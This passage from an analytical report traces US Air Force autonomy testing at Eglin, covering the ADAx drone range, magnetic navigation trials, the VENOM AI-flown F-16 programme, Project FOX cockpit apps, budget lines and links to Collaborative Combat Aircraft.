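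Four tests is certainly an undercount. Press officers write about firsts and visits, not routine flights, and some companies prefer to test quietly. One "test" might also mean a single flight or a week of them. The 2025 announcement is firmer evidence about the Osprey, ADAx's shared drone. If that was the first time the Osprey had carried an outside developer's software, then it had gone two years without flying any company's software. In that case, ADAx may have been busy with other aircraft, but companies were not yet regularly testing on the shared drone.

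AFWERX has also been slower to issue calls than it expected. In February 2024 Ralston said businesses would see several autonomy calls "in the near future", according to Clouse. The second call under the same solicitation came in March 2026 and focused on electric fixed-wing aircraft (AFWERX, 2026).

Paperwork slows testing, and AI might reduce it. In August 2023 the Air Force Test Center ran a four-day hackathon, sponsored by AFWERX, in which about 44 people from several bases tried six open-source generative AI models on test documents. They worked in a closed system that could hold sensitive but unclassified material. The hackathon's only link to ADAx is that Maj. Riley Livermore, an ADAx officer, called the idea a potential "game changer" for planning and reporting tests (King, *Latest Hackathon uses AI modeling for test planning*).

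### Magnetic navigation and drone airdrops

Magnetic navigation has advanced the most of the smaller plans that Eglin announced in February 2023, but mainly outside Eglin. At ADAx it remains one of the five techniques in the fly-off call, and no public account describes a magnetic system flying there. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, flew a Honeywell system on an Embraer 170 jet from the Seattle area to southern Alaska and back, according to Harper (2026), *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation*.

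Elezhar (2026), in *'MagNav' Sharpens Aircraft Navigation by 89% During Four-Hour GPS-Free Flight*, reports an 89% improvement for what seems to be the same flight. The remaining error depends on how far the aircraft would otherwise have drifted. If it would have drifted 10 km, an 89% improvement would still leave an error of 1.1 km, which is accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for landing.

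Magnetic navigation systems have also shrunk since the C-17 trials. In summer 2026, Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ flew one on Lumberjack, an uncrewed aircraft from a heavier class than the Osprey (D'Urso, 2026, *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations*). A version for a 50-pound drone now looks more plausible than it did when Eglin made its plans.

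The plan to drop autonomous drones from aircraft is less well documented. The Defense Post's *Osprey Drone Completes Maiden Test Flight for USAF Autonomy Experimentation* repeated it in 2023, and Air & Space Forces Magazine still listed it after the 2025 flights, but neither describes a drop. Eglin may have abandoned the plan, postponed it or carried it out without publicity.

### Opening ranges to industry

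The Army has since gone further than ADAx in opening its ranges to companies. In August 2026 it opened four ranges in Utah, Arizona, Mississippi and Michigan, and one overseas with US Africa Command. Driscoll promised access within 30 days of a request. Companies don't need an existing government contract, though ExecutiveGov notes that a request doesn't guarantee a particular site or date.

The Michigan range could compete with Eglin for navigation work. Companies can test drones there against electronic warfare modelled on conditions in Ukraine (Military Times, 2026), presumably including jammed GPS. The Army is offering its ranges for companies' "internal research, development and rapid experimentation" (U.S. Army, *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation*), which suggests that companies pay for their own tests. In the ADAx fly-off, by contrast, the government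 pays and the company receives an official report.

None of the Army's five sites is at Eglin, and the Air Force has not opened any ranges under a similar scheme. Seck reports that Massaro, the Test Center's commander, said in October 2026 that the service was working out what it could do "to maybe move forward in that direction", but gave no date and named no ranges. A company that wants to fly at Eglin presumably still needs a place in a programme such as Autonomy Prime or an arrangement for a specific test.

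## The VENOM F-16s and the link to Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Eglin's 2023 plans for ADAx included aircraft far larger than the Osprey. Under VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model), engineers modify F-16 fighters so that AI can fly them with a pilot aboard. The Air Force says the programme informs its work on Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fight alongside crewed fighters.

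A CCA's first job will be to carry more missiles. In April 2024 Lt. Gen. Richard Moore, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for plans and programs, said the service wanted "additional rails", the fittings that hold missiles, in the formations it sends forward. CCAs could later take on electronic warfare, reconnaissance and even refuelling, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kendall Will Fly on Autonomously-Piloted F-16*. The Air Force plans to field about 1,000 CCAs at around $30 million each, roughly a third the price of an F-35. On 17 June 2026 it awarded contracts for the first version, Increment 1, to General Atomics and Anduril (GovConWire's *Why the Air Force Wants $1B in FY27 for This UAS Program*).

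A fighter pilot can't steer several other jets by remote control during a battle. Each CCA therefore needs autonomy software that can carry out a general order, such as guarding one side of the formation.

### Why try the software in a crewed jet

The pilot of a VENOM F-16 can switch off new software if it makes a bad mistake and fly home, whereas the same mistake in an uncrewed jet may cause the test team to lose the aircraft. Engineers also know the F-16 well, so they have fewer possible causes to check when a modified one behaves unexpectedly.

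A crewed jet is useful for this work but not essential. TheBlaze's *AI-piloted jet completes successful test flight* reports that AI flew an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie jet for three hours at Eglin's test complex in late July 2023. This was within days of the Osprey's first flight and almost three years before the first VENOM flight.

Software that plans well for a 50-pound drone may be too slow for an F-16, because the fighter's speed leaves much less time to decide. Two drones flying head-on at 25 m/s each have 20 seconds to avoid a collision when they are a kilometre apart, while two fighters at 500 knots each have about two seconds from the same distance.

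An F-16 also carries the kind of equipment that software on a CCA would have to use. Maj. Gen. Evan Dertien, then commander of the Air Force Test Center, said in March 2023 that the VENOM jets would have electronic warning equipment and an AESA radar, which steers its beam electronically. Aviation Today quotes him as saying the software could then react to what those sensors pick up. The X-62A, an experimental F-16 that AI had already flown at Edwards Air Force Base, had few sensors.

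But the pilot also limits what the test team can try. In a level turn, the load on the aircraft and the pilot, as a multiple of normal gravity, is

n = 1 / cos φ

where φ is the angle of bank. The load is 2 g at 60 degrees and nearly 6 g at 80 degrees. Trained pilots can stand that for a while, but software could change the load suddenly and without warning them. The team has to rule out some manoeuvres that an empty aircraft could fly. A CCA will also handle differently from an F-16, so software developed on VENOM would probably need new low-level controls even if its tactics carried over.

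### How VENOM relates to ADAx

Eglin hosts both VENOM and ADAx, but later sources give less support for treating them as one effort. In February 2023 Eglin Air Force Base listed VENOM among the notable efforts under ADAx. By April 2024 the Air Force was saying that VENOM "complements" ADAx (Brewer and King (2024), in *F-16s to Be Modified for Autonomous Testing*), which suggests two separate programmes. DARPA (2026) describes VENOM as a joint effort with the Air Force that began under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, and doesn't mention ADAx.

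ACE is also older than ADAx. It developed AI that could dogfight (fight another aircraft at close range) and flew it on the X-62A. In December 2022, two months before the first ADAx meeting, that aircraft made 12 AI-driven test flights at Edwards, some with ACE software and some with the Air Force Research Laboratory's.

The two efforts also use different squadrons. The 413th Flight Test Squadron has run the drone flights at Duke Field, while the 40th Flight Test Squadron and the 85th Test and Evaluation Squadron share the VENOM work. VENOM is about air combat, whereas AFWERX described its part of ADAx as navigation and reconnaissance.

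The 96th Test Wing most likely put its autonomy projects under one heading in 2023, and VENOM then most likely continued as a separate programme. ADAx may have helped with the early planning. No public account credits it with the modifications, the AI or the flights, so VENOM's results belong to the Air Force and DARPA programme, not ADAx.

### From the first arrivals to AI control

The Air Force planned to modify six F-16s. According to King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, the first three reached Eglin by 1 April 2024 and the last landed on 1 April 2025, when three were already being modified.

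One physical change was the addition of an auto-throttle. An F-16 pilot steers through a computer that moves the control surfaces, but sets the engine's thrust with a hand lever. The auto-throttle lets the software also control thrust. Without it, the software could not fly the jet properly in a fight, because a fighter loses speed quickly in a hard turn.

While mechanics worked on the jets, engineers tested the AI in simulations that ran faster than real time. The simulations began in 2024 with one aircraft against another and had moved to two against two by April 2025. They covered combat within and beyond visual range. Maj. Trent McMullen of the 40th Flight Test Squadron said the team could run one scenario 1,000 times, study how the AI's decisions varied and recommend changes to the developers.

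That is an advantage over flying, because a mistake the AI makes once in a hundred attempts would appear about ten times in 1,000 runs. But the simulation will reveal the mistake only if it includes the cause, and a simulated radar may produce cleaner data than a real one.

The next tests used an F-16 flight simulator. Engineers planned to check that the AI could communicate with the aircraft's systems and that none of its commands could "break the aircraft or pilot", as King paraphrases McMullen. The jet has to stay within its limits whatever the AI orders. Unlike with the Osprey's watchdog, the AI could apparently ask for too tight a turn and remain in control while the aircraft flew a gentler one. There is no public information on whether the jets also carry TACE.

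Eglin hoped to have a fully modified jet ready for testing within 18 months of the first arrivals, or by about October 2025. The first check flights took place in June 2026, almost 27 months after those arrivals. The actual delay may be shorter than the nearly nine-month difference, because the 18-month target could have referred to ground testing, and the team spent months testing the engines and systems on the ground before the first flight.

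The June flights tested whether the aircraft worked safely with its new equipment. One took place on 26 June, according to a photo caption in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. In July the team flew with an AI agent in control (U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*). This was two years after the modifications began, according to D'Urso's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026).

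Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has published how many flights there were, how long the AI was in control, which manoeuvres it flew or who wrote it. The July flights show that AI can control a modified F-16, but not how well the AI flies or whether it can fight.

### The autonomy kit and the pilot's switch

The VENOM Autonomy Kit, which several contractors designed and installed under ACE, connects the AI to the jet's flight controls and to mission systems such as the sensors. The pilot flips a switch to move between human and AI control.

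The Air Force calls this arrangement "human-on-the-loop". The pilot supervises the AI and can stop it, but doesn't approve each action. Lt. Col. Joe Gagnon, who commanded the 85th Test and Evaluation Squadron in 2024, said pilots would be able to start and stop specific algorithms, which suggests they would have finer control than a single switch would give. Perhaps the switch turns everything off and other controls select the functions. Gagnon also ruled out flying the jets without a human involved.

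The switch's usefulness depends on the pilot's judgement of when to use it. At fighter speeds, a pilot may need several seconds to notice that a manoeuvre is wrong, work out why and take over, so the automatic limits matter even with someone in the cockpit.

The team automated the flight controls and sensors without changing the F-16's core software, according to Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, the DARPA programme manager at the time. Engineers can therefore replace the AI without proving again that the basic aircraft works, as with Near Earth Autonomy's two computers. The jet also behaves as usual for the pilot when the AI is off. The kit could in principle be installed in other F-16s, whereas the X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind.

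### What became of Project FOX

Project FOX, another item on Eglin's 2023 list, also avoids changing the manufacturer's code by giving outside developers a separate, government-controlled place on the aircraft for their apps. Maj. Allen Black, an F-22 test pilot and a founder of the project, said that previously only an aircraft's manufacturer could develop and install software on it (U.S. Air Force's *AFMC innovation team revolutionizing stealth fighter fleet*).

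FOX started outside ADAx. Its team presented it at a technology conference in Las Vegas in 2022, according to IT Revolution's *Project FOX “Operationalizing the NDS”* (2022). TWZ's *Project FoX Brings Tablet-Based Apps To F-35 Stealth Fighter Cockpits* reports that engineers streamed data from an F-35A to an ordinary tablet in the cockpit during an early ground test at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

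The project later produced working software on fighters. According to the U.S. Air Force, a team flew a version called the Open Systems Enclave on the F-22 and showed that the team could go from the first line of code to a flight in less than 60 days. An F-35 at Edwards then ran apps written for the F-22. Programmers at Hill Air Force Base in Utah updated the apps, and the Edwards squadron tested them again, all within 24 hours (Alert 5's *The F-22 and F-35 now have an “app store”*).

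FOX was still active in September 2025, when the computer-vision company Matroid announced a contract under it worth up to $25 million. *U.S. Air Force and Matroid announce new contract* (Zeller, 2025) lists the F-16, F-15EX, F-22 and F-35 among the aircraft the technology is meant to suit. The known tests took place at Nellis and Edwards, and no public account describes one at ADAx.

FOX and VENOM solve different problems. A pilot can ignore bad advice from a FOX app, but a VENOM jet acts immediately on a bad choice by its AI, so VENOM needs stricter limits. The two could still fit together, with the AI running on FOX aboard the jet, but no source says that the VENOM kit uses FOX.

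### VENOM's budget

VENOM and AFWERX are funded from different budget lines, which is another reason to treat VENOM as separate from ADAx. For fiscal 2024 the Air Force requested nearly $119 million for Autonomous Collaborative Platforms, a research line that continued the earlier Skyborg work. Nearly $50 million of this was for VENOM, and about $69 million was for an Experimental Operations Unit, which would study how squadrons could best use CCAs with crewed aircraft.

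The budget line ended up with $110.9 million, according to the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025). Even if VENOM absorbed the whole shortfall of about $8 million, it would have received about $42 million, unless the Air Force moved more money between the two projects. For fiscal 2025, the request for VENOM fell to just under $17 million, and Congress provided $50.7 million for the whole line.

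Later totals do not show VENOM's share. The table compares VENOM's budget line with the one for CCA development. The fiscal 2024 figures come from the Department of Defense, and those for the other years come from the Department of War.

| Research line | Fiscal 2024, actual | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, total | Fiscal 2027, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Collaborative Platforms | $110.9m | $49.0m | $63.5m | $57.2m |
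| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | no separate figure | $688.5m | $827.3m | $1,373.7m |

The 2027 request for CCA development is 24 times the size of the budget line that VENOM shares. The Air Force also wants $996.5 million to start buying CCAs and $150 million in advance for 2028 purchases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*.

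These sums are easy to confuse because some official CCA totals probably include VENOM. The Air Force put its fiscal 2024 CCA request at $522 million, and Aviation Today calculates that most of the $130 million outside the main fighter programme was for Autonomous Collaborative Platforms. VENOM may also cost more than the Air Force's figures show, since DARPA presumably paid for at least part of the equipment.

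### Several aircraft, beyond visual range

DARPA plans to use the VENOM jets in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). AI now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. AIR focuses on combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side.

Long-range combat is closer to what a CCA will do, and it is harder in a different way. In a close dogfight, the AI mostly has to out-turn an opponent whose position it knows. At long range, it has to act on radar contacts that may be wrong or out of date, decide when a missile shot is worth taking, and avoid sending two aircraft after the same target. Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs in such conditions and how far people can trust it.

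Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, who took over AIR from Valpiani in summer 2026, described moving from single aircraft to several over at least the following year (Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*). No public account describes a VENOM flight with several AI-controlled jets or gives results from any flight after July 2026.

The X-62A is also still in use. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its AI had flown the aircraft through manoeuvres to evade missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*. VENOM's advantage over the X-62A is that it has more jets, which AIR needs for formations.

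### Whether VENOM has informed CCA

The Air Force has said since 2024 that VENOM "informs" CCA. Gagnon said the team would go as fast as it safely could "to ensure we get CCA flying as quickly as possible".

Data from AI-controlled VENOM flights can't have shaped the software on the first CCA prototypes, because those flights began too late. In July 2024, less than four months after the first VENOM F-16s arrived at Eglin, the Air Force picked five companies to build autonomy software for CCAs (Albon, 2024, *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*). By the time it awarded the Increment 1 contracts in June 2026, Collins Aerospace had started semi-autonomous flight tests with General Atomics, and Shield AI had done the same with Anduril. AI first controlled a VENOM jet in July 2026.

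The simulations are a more plausible source of early help because they began in 2024. Engineers could have passed on scenarios, test methods or lessons about the AI's behaviour long before an F-16 flew. But no public source identifies any software, data or test method that went from VENOM to CCA. In 2026 DARPA still described the benefit as a future one, saying AIR's results "will enable" later operations, including CCA programmes.

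The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that nothing passed between VENOM and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. HigherGov's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* notes that the programme's contract details are not available at an unclassified level. People may also have moved between the two efforts, as they did between Edwards and ADAx. For now, the claim that VENOM "informs" the programme is best read as a statement of VENOM's purpose.

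VENOM could still be useful for decisions the Air Force has yet to make. In 2026 the Air Force gave six companies places on a six-year contract for CCA autonomy software, and paid Anduril, Collins and Shield AI to start a competition with two six-month phases. It expects to choose a main supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027. For Increment 2, up to six aircraft designs could move forward after a concept phase that may end by May 2027 (Novelly (2026), in *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

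The Air Force requires CCA software to follow a standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture so that, in principle, it can move a program from one type of aircraft to another. Nobody has said publicly that the VENOM kit follows the same standard, but if it does, a company could try new tactics on an F-16 with a pilot aboard and then load much of the same software onto a CCA.

The Air Force can also test CCAs directly. In September 2026 it was preparing to fly them in the Emerald Flag exercise, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*. As such flights become routine, the main reason to use an F-16 as a stand-in will increasingly be for tests that are too risky to try without a pilot aboard.
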